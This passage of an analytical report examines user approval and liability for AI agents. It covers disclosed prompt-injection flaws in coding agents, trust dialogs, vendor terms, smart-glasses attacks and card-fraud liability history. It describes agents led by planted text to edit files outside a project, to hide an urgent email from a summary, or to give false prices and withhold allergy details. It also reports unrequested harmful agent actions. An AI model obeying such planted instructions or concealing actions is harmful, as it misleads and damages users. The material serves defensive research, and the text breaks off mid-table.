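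Even with so many false alarms, automatic detection can be much cheaper than relying on users to read every prompt. Suppose a classifier with the same accuracy costs 10 cents a session to run, and each alert takes a minute of the user's time, at $50 an hour. A million sessions would cost about $108,400, or $1,140 for each of the 95 hijackings caught. If users instead read 20 prompts per session, for ten seconds each, and caught half of the 100 hijackings, their time would cost about $2.8 million, or $55,600 per hijacking caught. Even if the classifier caught only 20 hijackings, it would cost about $5,400 for each, a tenth of the cost of relying on users.

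These are averages, and the attacks that get past a classifier are likely to be those that most resemble what the user wanted. Running the same classifier for longer will not catch them. For a payment to a new account, the cheapest remaining defence may be to ask the employee one clear question.

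## What do vendors say a user's approval means?

A vendor can treat a user's approval both as a safeguard against a bad action and as the user's acceptance of responsibility for what follows. The main issue in two 2026 disputes was whether approval can make the user responsible when the approval request left out something important. In their terms of service and safety pages, vendors mostly assume that it can.

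### A hidden change in six coding agents

*GhostApproval* (July 2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports the same kind of flaw in six coding agents. A malicious project could get the agent to change files outside the project without the user's informed approval. In Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, the confirmation prompt did not show what the agent would really change. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf made the change before the user could refuse it, and Augment did not ask for approval. Wiz had told the vendors about the flaw in February and March.

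| Vendor | First report | Response by publication on July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Antigravity) | February 26 | Released a fix on May 22 |
| Amazon (Amazon Q Developer) | March 5 | Released a fix on May 27 |
| Cursor | February 27 | Released a fix on June 5 |
| Augment | February 12 | Acknowledged the report on February 24, no fix |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | March 2 | Acknowledged the report on June 23, no fix |
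| Anthropic (Claude Code) | February 14 | Rejected the report on February 15 |

The three vendors that fixed the flaw took 83 to 98 days. They were half of the six vendors, although Wiz describes those that chose to fix the problem as the majority. Amazon told Wiz that its update would install automatically, so most customers would not have to do anything.

Anthropic replied that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the vendor's statement of which attacks its product is meant to withstand. Its reasons were that the user had confirmed at the start that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* summarises this as the view that a user who does both "owns that decision".

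Wiz noticed that later versions of Claude Code warned users in this situation, and asked whether its report had prompted the change. Anthropic first declined to comment. On July 7, it told Wiz that this reply had been automatic and that, after an internal review, it had shipped the warning on February 5, nine days before the report.

If so, Wiz's report cannot have caused the change. But Anthropic says the warning first appeared in version 2.1.32, while Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Neither company explains the difference. The warning may not have appeared in Wiz's test, or it may not have covered the case Wiz tested.

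Anthropic's reply also shows that a company may defend against a danger it calls "outside our threat model". Anthropic had added a warning about this danger ten days before saying that its product was not meant to withstand it. Users can benefit from such a protection, but they have no promise that it will stay. The label determines whether the company treats a report as a vulnerability, and so affects whether customers hear about it. Cursor and Amazon both gave the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, while Anthropic closed its ticket as "Informative".

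### What does trusting a folder cover?

The other dispute was about trust dialogs in four command-line coding tools. In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky objected that marking a folder as trusted also lets the project start its own programs, with access to files elsewhere on the computer. The dialogs differ in how much of this they disclose.

| Tool | What the dialog tells the user about these programs |
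|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Warns about them and lists them by name |
| Cursor CLI | Warns about them in general terms |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Does not mention them, but notes that Claude can "execute files here" |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | Does not mention them |

In all four tools, the preselected answer is to trust the folder. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, an earlier version of Claude Code's dialog explicitly warned that a project could run code this way. It also let the user trust the folder with the feature switched off, an option Anthropic has since removed.

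Anthropic declined this report too. According to Utevsky, the company holds that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's whole configuration. Consistent with this, in October 2025 it fixed a flaw that let a project's programs start before the user had answered the dialog, because that crossed the consent boundary. Anthropic considers the boundary to be working as designed when the programs start after the user accepts.

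A good argument for this position is that a developer who trusts a project will usually go on to run its code, and malicious code can do the same damage without an agent's help. The boundary also has to be somewhere, and one rule that covers the whole folder is easy to state.

Help Net Security points out that developers usually inspect an unfamiliar project before running it. Many would now use a coding agent for this, but they have to answer the dialog before the agent has read anything.

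Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to choose the boundary, but argues that a reasonable user would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and wouldn't expect to give programs access to everything outside it too. Utevsky also notes that when a project tries to switch off Claude Code's permission prompts, Anthropic shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default. Anthropic answered that the two settings work on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. Even so, the warning shows that Anthropic can write a dialog that names a specific risk and makes refusal the default.

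The consent argument is weakest when no user is present to approve anything. Anthropic's *How we approach security*, the safety page for Claude Code, says the tool skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively, for example on a server that tests new code. The only person who could then be said to have agreed is whoever set up the server, perhaps months before a stranger submitted the code.

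Other companies take the same view as Anthropic. After Anthropic replied, Adversa AI checked the other three tools and decided that this was an industry convention, not a flaw it could report to one vendor. Google and Cursor fixed the hidden change in their coding agents, but their command-line tools still make trust the default answer. Both research teams work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in such findings, but anyone can easily check the wording of a dialog.

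### When is consent informed?

Wiz argues that informed consent requires accurate information, so if an approval prompt names one file and the agent changes another, the user's consent is "formally present but substantively empty". SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* doubts that uninformed consent is legal consent, though that is for courts to decide.

An approval can be uninformed even if nothing in the prompt is false. The misleading prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity gave users a wrong idea of the action. The vaguer trust dialogs were accurate but left out part of what the user was permitting. In the invoice case, the prompt might show every payment detail correctly but leave out the supplier's old account number.

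A simple calculation shows what the missing information is worth. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 projects that developers open are malicious. If the dialog looks the same for all of them, it tells the developer nothing, and the chance that any one project is malicious stays at 0.1%. Now suppose the dialog lists the programs that will start, and that an unfamiliar program appears in 80% of malicious projects and 5% of safe ones. A developer would then see an unfamiliar program in 80 malicious projects and 4,995 safe ones, so the chance that such a project is malicious is

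80 ÷ (80 + 4,995), or about 1.6%.

If an attack would cost $2,000, the expected loss rises from $2 to about $32. Spending ten minutes inspecting the project costs about $8 at $50 an hour. With the uninformative dialog, inspection is not worth the time, so clicking "yes" is sensible. With the list, inspection is worthwhile for about one project in 20, assuming the inspection would reveal the problem. The developer becomes more careful without becoming more diligent, because the dialog now shows which projects are worth inspecting.

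More disclosure is not always better, though. In the browser game about approving commands, many players missed harmful scripts displayed just above the prompt. Users would probably also miss harmful settings in a dialog that listed every setting in a project. Utevsky compared the wording of the four dialogs but did not study how people respond to them, so it is unknown whether users of Gemini CLI refuse more often than users of Copilot CLI.

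A workable standard would require the prompt to show any fact that the vendor's software can establish and that would probably change the user's answer. The prompts that hid the real change clearly fail this standard. Wiz recommends that the software work out which file an edit will really affect before it displays the prompt, and warn the user if that file is outside the project. In the invoice case, the prompt should show that the account number is new if the agent has access to the company's payment records. Otherwise, the vendor has nothing to disclose, and the approval's reliability depends on the employee's memory.

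By this standard, Anthropic's two approvals do not make up for each other. When the user trusted the folder, they could not know which edits would follow, and when they approved the edit, they could not see what it would change. If trusting the folder already covered every edit, the later prompt had no security purpose; otherwise, the prompt needed to be accurate.

Consent also means more when the user has a real alternative. The old Claude Code dialog let a developer leave the project's programs switched off and continue working. That option is gone, so a developer with doubts must either accept the risk or not use the agent in that folder.

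### Responsibility in the terms of service

The disputes concerned particular prompts, but vendors also set out responsibility in general terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, have a section on agents (which OpenAI calls "dots") and related features. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this section to September 30. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual subscribers, and Microsoft (2025) has terms for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant. Google's equivalent statement for Chrome's agent is on a help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

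| Vendor | Who is responsible for the agent's actions | What the user has to do | What happens to losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user, including for content the agent shares and payments it makes | Set clear instructions and limits, review actions, monitor accounts | The user takes payment errors to the bank or payment provider |
| Anthropic | The user, for "all Actions" | Confirm independently that actions are accurate before relying on them | The user acts at their own risk, and Anthropic caps its liability |
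| Google | The user, including for mistakes and unexpected purchases | Review the plan, monitor the task, read confirmation requests closely | The help page does not cover this |
| Microsoft | The user, who is "solely responsible" for actions and their consequences | Use their own judgement and check information before acting | The user takes disputes to the merchant or payment provider |

All four vendors make the user responsible, but their wording may not cover manipulated actions equally well. Microsoft defines actions as tasks that Copilot carries out "on your behalf at your request", and OpenAI also refers to what agents do on the user's behalf. An employee who asked an agent to pay Contoso did not request a payment to a thief, and could argue that the agent made that payment on the thief's behalf. Google's wording leaves less room for this argument because it covers unexpected results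 and appears on a page that also explains prompt injection.

Anthropic's terms give the clearest idea of the vendor's liability share under a contract. They exclude liability for damages as far as the law allows, and cap the rest at the greater of $100 and the customer's last six months of payments. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120. If a manipulated payment cost that person $1,000, Anthropic would bear no more than 12% of the loss. In the earlier example, the vendor built its defence only if its share was above 37.5%. However, the law, voluntary refunds or lost reputation could raise a vendor's share above what its contract sets.

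Under the same terms, users of Claude also agree to indemnify Anthropic (cover its losses and legal costs) if their use of the service, including the agent's actions, leads to claims from other people. Microsoft's Copilot terms include a similar clause. If an attacker made an agent leak a colleague's details and the colleague sued the vendor, the vendor could try to make the user pay. Few consumers could pay a large bill, so such clauses may do more to discourage claims than to recover money.

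Vendors can accept losses by contract. OpenAI promises to cover its business customers against claims that its models' output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer switched off or ignored relevant safety features. OpenAI could likewise cover losses from actions an agent was manipulated into taking, provided the customer had left its protections on, but its service terms include no such promise.

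Loyal Agents, a project that calls for vendors to accept duties such as loyalty and care towards users, reviewed the terms of four consumer AI products before OpenAI added its section on agents. None of the terms included such duties, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Some of the language in vendors' terms is probably just legal habit. Microsoft's terms describe Copilot as being "for entertainment purposes only", which is hard to reconcile with its ability to carry out tasks. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes* reports that the company intends to change the wording. Such a clause is weak evidence of how a company's engineers think about security.

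### Instructions to watch the agent

Safety pages are more specific about what users should do. Google says that monitoring Chrome's agent while it works is "the most important way to protect against risk", and that its own safeguards are not meant to replace the user's monitoring. Those safeguards are substantial, since the agent asks for confirmation, keeps to websites relevant to the task, and may hand control to the user for the final step of a payment.

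The number of tasks the product allows makes the advice difficult to follow. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can request up to 200 tasks a day, and the agent can work on more than one at a time. If each task took three minutes, watching them all one after another would take ten hours. Google says to be extra watchful with important tasks and sensitive accounts, so a user could reasonably watch only those. But an attacker can plant text on any page the agent visits, including one the user considers unimportant.

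Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers a separate agent, has the same problem. It calls active supervision the most important protection, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks because the user may be offline and unable to stop them. Yet it suggests having the agent summarise unread email and archive unimportant messages every morning at seven, while warning that attackers may hide instructions in places such as email. The page also describes a button that confirms all of the agent's proposed tasks at once.

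OpenAI's terms are more flexible, since they ask for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". A user who glances at a restaurant booking and checks a bank transfer carefully would seem to comply. But people usually judge what was appropriate after something has gone wrong, when the consequences look obvious.

Anthropic has moved furthest from this approach in its coding agent. Its safety page says that in auto mode, a classifier reviews actions "instead of you". Under "User responsibility", the same page makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approval. The two statements are consistent if the second applies only to actions that the agent still asks about. But subscribers' terms make them responsible for all actions, including those that the classifier approved without asking them. As with Anthropic's browsing agent, users remain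 responsible even after handing over much of the checking.

Perplexity has emphasised user permission in its Comet browser. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that Comet asks users whether they want to browse manually or let the assistant do it, and shows each step in a side panel. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* adds that the assistant asks before it takes sensitive actions. These controls help people who want to limit the agent, and they also mean that when something goes wrong, there will often be a record that the user allowed it.

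### Shared responsibility

The industry's joint position is less one-sided than the terms of service. In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum shares responsibility among developers, deployers, users, tool suppliers and the websites that agents visit. It reasons that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted, so users need to understand what they are granting. It also recognises that some users are more skilled than others, which the terms of service do not account for.

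The brief recommends that security guidance for each party cover the layers that party directly controls, a principle that could settle many disputes about approval. Users control which tasks they give an agent and which accounts it can reach, but not what a confirmation prompt displays or which answer a trust dialog preselects. On this principle, a user who connects an agent to a bank account for no good reason bears some responsibility for the result, while vendors are responsible for prompts that hide the real change.

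However, the brief is weak as a commitment because it mostly lists what each party can do and sets no minimum for any of them. A vendor could endorse all of it without changing its terms of service.

### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility without matching control is a familiar problem in other kinds of automation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when a system fails, even though the operator barely controlled it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

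One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system and called for better-designed controls, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

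Elish argues that the operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information, while the plant's automatic system had received the reading they lacked. The coding agents' misleading prompts are a close parallel. The user made the final decision, but the prompt did not show what the edit would really do, which the software could have found out. If an attacker had exploited the flaw, an investigator who looked only at the record would have seen that the user trusted the folder and approved the edit.

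The comparison is less exact in other ways. The operators at Three Mile Island could not choose how much of the plant to automate, whereas the user of an AI agent can often withhold access, turn on a sandbox or refuse an action. Blaming someone who switches off every prompt and gives an agent the company's passwords would not be the kind of mistake Elish describes, because that person had a good deal of control. Elish's account also relies heavily on how the press reports accidents. In the two disputes of 2026, there were no known victims to blame, and the trade press mostly criticized the vendors. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the flaw turned approval prompts into "a rubber stamp".

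AI vendors' terms also name the responsible person before anything has gone wrong, whereas at Three Mile Island that happened only after the accident. Elish allows that a crumple zone can be intentional or unintentional, so the concept describes who takes the blame without explaining why a vendor arranged things that way.

The idea fits best in the workplace. In the invoice case, the employer chose the agent, an administrator set its permissions and the vendor designed the prompt. The employee controlled only one click. The idea fits much less well when a home user ignores a clear warning and connects an agent to a savings account, although the terms of service would treat both approvals in much the same way.

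## Where do AI agents differ from headsets?

Taking off a headset that causes nausea and refusing a payment to a wrong account number are both user-side defences. The wearer notices nausea without looking for it, but an employee has to check the account number to notice that it is wrong. This difference strongly affects whether the user or the company is the cheapest cost avoider.

### Comparing the two point by point

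The table lists nausea and deceptive virtual objects in separate columns because a wearer is well placed to deal with nausea but badly placed to deal with deceptive objects.

| Question | Nausea in a headset | Deceptive object in a headset | Altered invoice payment by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user feel the harm? | Usually | Often not | No |
| Does stopping undo it? | Mostly, though symptoms can linger | Not if the wearer has already fallen or bought something | Often not, once the money has moved |
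| Does the compromised system also produce what the user sees when deciding? | No, the symptoms come from the body | Yes, but the wearer can touch the object | Yes, unless the user checks elsewhere |
| How many decisions are there? | About one per session, when symptoms start | Potentially one for every object | Up to hundreds of prompts a day |
| Does the harm reach other people? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, including employers and suppliers |
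| Can the attacker profit? | Hardly | Yes, from advertisements and biased sales | Yes, directly |
| Can one company fix it for everyone? | No, each application controls its own movement and effects | Partly, if the headset maker labels virtual objects | Partly, since a vendor can update its own customers' agents |

A headset wearer has to decide only when something feels wrong, but an AI agent prompts its user whether or not anything is wrong. The user therefore has to find the rare bad action among many good ones. A wearer would have the same problem if they had to question every object in view.

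A headset user's nausea is also evidence of an attack, and the attacker's software cannot easily hide it. An agent's user, however, often relies on a report from the system the attacker has steered. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline. A log of the agent's actions would reveal the change, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

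Wearers can check a deceptive object by touching it. In the Vision Pro experiment, Wang and colleagues found that touch was consistently more reliable than sight for telling real objects from virtual ones. But an attacker can exploit even this check, since touching a fake block started the advertisement. The equivalent check for the invoice is to consult a source the attacker doesn't control, for example by phoning Contoso, which takes much longer than touching a block.

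Quick feedback helped the wearers too. By the end of the block task, 19 of the 26 participants had worked out that touching virtual blocks started the advertisements, although 15 had mistaken a fake block for a real one more than once. An employee who approves the altered payment may not learn of the mistake until Contoso asks for its money weeks later, so they have little chance to improve with practice.

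A headset wearer who feels sick bears most of the harm and so has a good reason to act. One developer interviewed by Cai and colleagues considered physiology attacks less damaging because "it's impacting an individual user". Headsets can also harm other people, for example by recording bystanders, who cannot protect themselves by taking the headset off.

The harm from agents often goes beyond the user. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions from May and June 2026 on a scale from 0, for acts like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for harm such as leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so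 these rates do not describe ordinary use. People who choose manual approval may also do different work, and the figures do not separate attacks from the agent's own mistakes. Still, they show that serious harm can reach employers and their customers despite an approval step.

Several of the headset developers pointed out that an attacker gains little from making a stranger feel sick. An attacker who redirects a payment made by an AI agent gets the money, and that profit makes attacks more likely and gives attackers a reason to keep trying.

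Security problems are easier to fix in agents than in headsets. Anthropic made automatic review the default for new coding sessions on several plans at once, and most customers did not have to configure anything. Wang and colleagues saw no such remedy for their headset attacks. These exploit the limits of human perception, so reporting a flaw to one company would not be enough. Responsibility is also more scattered in headset software. Thirteen of the 23 developers told Cai and colleagues that people in their field tend to rely blindly on packages written by others. The contrast is only partial, though, because an AI vendor's update does not protect its rivals' customers, whose agents may have the same weakness.

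### The model applied to a headset

The earlier model of vendor care and user effort leads to a different conclusion for nausea. Suppose, for illustration, that nausea costs a wearer $5 a year, and that taking the headset off when symptoms start costs $0.50 in lost time and removes 90% of the harm. Suppose also that the developer, like the AI vendor in the earlier example, could remove 80% of the harm for $3 per user.

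If nobody acts, the total cost is $5. If only the developer acts, it is $4 ($3 for the defence and $1 of remaining harm). If only the wearer acts, it is $1. If both act, it is $3.60. The wearer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, and would still be cheaper than the developer even if taking off the headset removed only a little over 30% of the harm.

Even a developer liable for every loss would leave the defence out if it could count on wearers to protect themselves, because the $3 defence would then prevent only another 40 cents of harm. In a case like this, relying on the user is not a sign of misplaced incentives.

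For the agent in the invoice example, the expected loss was $10 a year, and the user's checking cost $40 and reduced that loss by 15%. The next table moves the headset figures closer to the agent's.

| Case | Total cost if only the user acts | Total cost if only the company acts |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Expected loss rises to $10 | $1.50 | $5.00 |
| Loss is $10 and the user prevents only 15% | $9.00 | $5.00 |
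| Loss is $10 and the user's effort costs $40 | $41.00 | $5.00 |
| All three changes, as in the invoice example | $48.50 | $5.00 |

A larger loss alone does not reverse the result, but either of the other changes does, so an agent's user would have to be both good at catching attacks and quick about it. To do better than the vendor, even a user who prevented 90% of the loss would have to spend less than $4 a year on checking, which is under five minutes at $50 an hour.

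Sometimes the vendor and the user should both act. Suppose checking costs the user only $0.50 a year, the expected loss is $10, and the user catches the same share of attacks whether or not the vendor has a defence. If that share is below 25%, the vendor should act alone, because the user's checking costs more than it saves. If it is above 62.5%, the user should act alone. In between, the total cost is lowest when both act. A rare, clear prompt that catches half of the remaining attacks would therefore be worth adding to the vendor's defence.

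The totals don't show who bears the loss, which affects whether the user will run the check. A headset wearer spends $0.50 to avoid $4.50 of their own discomfort. With a $10 loss and the same cheap, effective check, a user who bears less than about 5.6% of the loss saves less than the $0.50 the check costs. An employee spending the company's money could easily be in that position.

### Noticing the harm and undoing it

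The share of harm a user prevents depends on two things: the chance, n, that the user notices the problem and acts on it, and the share of the loss, u, that acting then saves. The share prevented is n × u. Some invented figures show how much this varies, even on the same device:

| Case | Notices and acts (n) | Loss saved by acting (u) | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nausea in a headset | 95% | 95% | 90% |
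| Leaning on a virtual table | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered payment, at the confirmation prompt | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Altered payment, found on a bank statement | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Files an agent has overwritten, with a backup | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The dividing line is whether the user can notice the harm and reverse it, and both headsets and AI agents can cause harms that fall on either side. A headset wearer who leans on a virtual table notices that it isn't there only while falling, whereas someone whose agent has overwritten a file can restore it. But an attack on what a headset wearer perceives can be as hard to spot as a manipulated action by an agent.

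An agent's user is better placed than a headset wearer in two ways. A confirmation prompt comes before the harm, so a user who refuses avoids all of it, whereas a wearer finds out that something is wrong only by starting to feel ill. Many of an agent's actions can also be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, which are individual actions by agents, made through the company's programming interface. Only 0.8% were actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement.

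These figures say less about attacks than about ordinary work. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic had a limited view of its customers' systems. Software engineering, where developers often keep earlier versions of their files, accounted for nearly half of the calls. Small percentages also add up: if each action has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a job of 100 actions includes at least one is

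1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

Attackers choose actions that serve their goals. A thief wants money or data, and neither is easy to get back once stolen.

The 0.8% figure is more useful for deciding where to put prompts. An agent that takes 500 actions a day and asks for approval only before irreversible ones would ask about four times. Its user would make almost as few decisions as a headset wearer, but each would still need careful thought, and the vendor's software would have to identify the irreversible actions correctly.

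### When the headset contains a language model

AI agents and headsets are merging. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes smart glasses as becoming platforms that combine perception, reasoning and action. In November 2026, Google opened pre-orders for glasses with a camera and hands-free help from its Gemini model (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*).

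Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, tested attacks on four systems that combine XR with language models, running on Meta's Quest 3 headset, Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, Android and Microsoft's HoloLens 2. In each case, they left the user's request unchanged and altered something around it, such as the scene in front of the camera or text that other software could edit. For the Ray-Ban glasses, they changed only the physical surroundings. For the other three systems, they assumed that a developer had unknowingly added a malicious package, the kind of careless reliance that Cai and colleagues' interviewees described.

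The altered systems gave false prices and calorie counts, read out advertisements, withheld allergy information and gave misleading directions. None of this would make a wearer feel ill. Taking off the glasses protects only wearers who already doubt the assistant they asked for help. A shopper could still read the label on the packet, but the assistant is meant to make that unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues also identify a commercial motive, since a company could win a rival's customers by making the rival's drink appear more expensive.

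No ordinary wearers took part in these demonstrations, so they show that the systems can mislead people, but not how often people would believe the systems. Some of the failures involved no attacker. For example, the Ray-Ban assistant suggested how long to microwave a bowl without detecting the metal spoon in it.

The company's side of the defence was also weak. On the HoloLens system, which writes code for virtual objects, the researchers asked GPT-5 to check 14 malicious instructions and the code they produced, and it detected 6. The researchers tested it only on malicious examples, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Even so, their recommendations are for developers, who, unlike wearers, can restrict what other packages change, mark the virtual parts of an image before sending it to a model, and choose stronger models.

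In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at text placed in the wearer's surroundings. They used photographs taken with AI glasses in more than 200 real places and tested 12 models. The highest attack success rate was 60% in real settings and 96% in simulations. Some of the text was hard for people to see, or in a language the wearer could not read, so even an attentive wearer might miss the attack.

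The most serious example is a visually impaired person who asks the glasses whether it is safe to walk ahead. That person cannot easily check the answer by looking, and if they notice a mistake only once they are on the stairs, it is too late. Taking the glasses off would also remove the help they provide. Li, Wang and colleagues built two defences that require nothing from the wearer. One hides suspicious text before the model processes the image, and the other detects and weakens the text's influence inside the model. Both made attacks less successful on the researchers' own images while largely preserving the glasses' usefulness.

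People can now spend money through some glasses as well. AAP's *Rokid and Ant International Announce Integration of Smart Glasses Payment Capability* reports that wearers can start and confirm payments through Rokid's glasses. According to the payment service Alipay+, the wearer scans a payment code, sees or states the amount, and says "confirm". The system then checks the wearer's identity by voice.

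This confirmation prompt has the same weakness as the one for the invoice. A wearer can correct a wrong amount by saying a different one, but if the code belongs to a thief, the amount may be right and the payee wrong. Voice recognition establishes who approved the payment, not whether they knew where it was going, and taking off the glasses afterwards does not reverse it. A payment limit, which Alipay+ lets users manage, would cap the loss even if the wearer noticed nothing.

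## Who pays for the loss, and does moving liability change what firms build?

If vendors rely on users for defence because vendors don't bear the losses, making them pay should change what they build. AI agents are too new for before-and-after figures, but lawmakers and card companies have shifted payment fraud losses between customers, banks and shops several times. Those shifts are the best available guide to how companies respond when they have to cover a loss.

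### The $50 limit for American cardholders

Before 1971, the terms of most American credit cards made holders pay for a thief's purchases until they reported the card missing. Dees (1971), in *Credit Card Protection Under the Truth in Lending Act*, describes a driver who left a Texaco card with a petrol station attendant and four months later received a $570 bill for someone else's purchases. A New York court made the driver pay, reasoning that anyone who kept and used the card had accepted the terms printed on it. AI vendors' terms of service rely on much the same principle.

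Congress then limited the holder's liability to $50 for unauthorised use after January 24, 1971. A card company that wanted more had to prove that the holder had authorised the purchases. TIME reported that companies had a "new incentive to crack down on credit-card fraud", and estimated that thieves had taken $30 million in goods and services from 15 major oil companies the year before.

Both accounts date from 1971, which was too early to tell whether theft had fallen. Even a large fall would have been hard to attribute to the $50 limit, because the same law also banned companies from sending cards nobody had requested, set stiff criminal penalties for card fraud and required a way of identifying authorised users.

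Dees expected card companies to absorb most losses and pass on part of the cost through higher prices. Dees also saw that a company could avoid the limit on a cardholder's liability by showing that the holder had authorised someone else to use the card, for example by asking a friend to take it and fill up the car. The same question of authority now arises when a customer gives an AI agent access to a card.

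Card networks later went further than the law and promised customers zero liability. Douglass explains in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* that the networks wanted customers to trust cards and use them more. A company may therefore accept losses voluntarily if doing so attracts business. Douglass also argues that this protection almost certainly makes some customers careless, but the evidence is thin. In a Canadian survey, 60% of people did not shield their PIN when they thought nobody was watching. The survey could not show whether they would have been more careful with less protection.

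### Chip cards

On October 1, 2015, American card networks changed who paid for fraud in shops. If a bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it, the shop now paid for the loss. If both the bank and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. The networks had announced the change three or four years earlier.

Shops and banks responded quickly. Visa (2019) reports that the number of American shops accepting its chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) reports that the share of in-person payments using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

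The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa reported that losses from counterfeit cards were 62% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015, and 87% lower at shops that had upgraded. Hayashi looked at debit cards over a longer period. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but had risen to $9.10 by 2021. On smaller networks that traditionally require a PIN, it rose from $3.20 to $4.40 and then fell to $1.70.

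The two sets of figures measure different things. Visa compares dollar losses in two single months and includes credit cards, while Hayashi's rates allow for growth in spending and cover two more years. In those years, criminals may have copied more cards by attaching devices to cash machines and fuel pumps. They could put the copied data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal would read the magnetic stripe instead.

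American networks also weakened the reform. Many other countries paired the chip with a PIN, but Visa, Mastercard and similar networks asked for a signature instead, and dropped that requirement in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on those networks rose from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.50 in 2021. In Australia and France, the rate was below $1 per $10,000.

A shop could escape liability by installing a terminal, whether or not fraud fell, and most shops did. A law that protected AI vendors from liability once they installed a particular defence would probably spread that defence just as fast. But vendors would have little reason to improve it when attackers found a way around it.

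The change did move losses. An early study from the Kansas City Fed found that shops' loss rate on in-person payments verified by signature had risen sixfold. By 2021, on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, shops were losing $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person debit spending, banks $4.30 and cardholders $2.50. Cardholders' losses had risen although their legal protection had not changed. Hayashi suggests that banks may have made refunds harder to get or customers may have become more negligent, but the cause is unknown.

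*Private Disordering* (2011), a study of card networks' rules, argues that losses often fall on the party least able to refuse the terms, even if that party can do little to prevent the losses. A shop that needs to accept cards, for example, cannot easily reject a network's terms. Private rules can therefore shift a loss to someone other than the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost.

### A prompt that moved the loss

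Card networks also gave online shops a reason to ask customers for a password at checkout. If a shop does this through Verified by Visa or Mastercard SecureCode, the customer's bank rather than the shop bears the loss when a payment is fraudulent.

According to a 2012 conference paper published by the Kansas City Fed, this is perhaps the most successful authentication protocol ever, despite its poor technical design, because shops had strong incentives to adopt it. The paper adds that in many countries the loss then fell on cardholders, on the grounds that someone had used their password. The worry that liability will produce more confirmation prompts as legal cover therefore has a close precedent.

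The prompt spread much less in the United States. Douglass explains that American banks had little reason to promote a system that annoyed their customers and made them liable for losses that shops would otherwise have borne. A later Kansas City Fed briefing confirms that this kind of check remained less common there than in Australia, Britain and the EU. Companies seem more willing to add prompts that reduce their own losses than prompts that reduce someone else's.

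### Britain's reimbursement rule

The altered invoice most resembles what British regulators call authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into approving a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable.

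Before the new rule, many banks reimbursed victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members returned 68% of the money their customers lost, while most other firms returned 17%. The rule changed incentives most for firms that received stolen money, because they had generally paid nothing.

The regulator commissioned an evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which measured scams by the date they happened.

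| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
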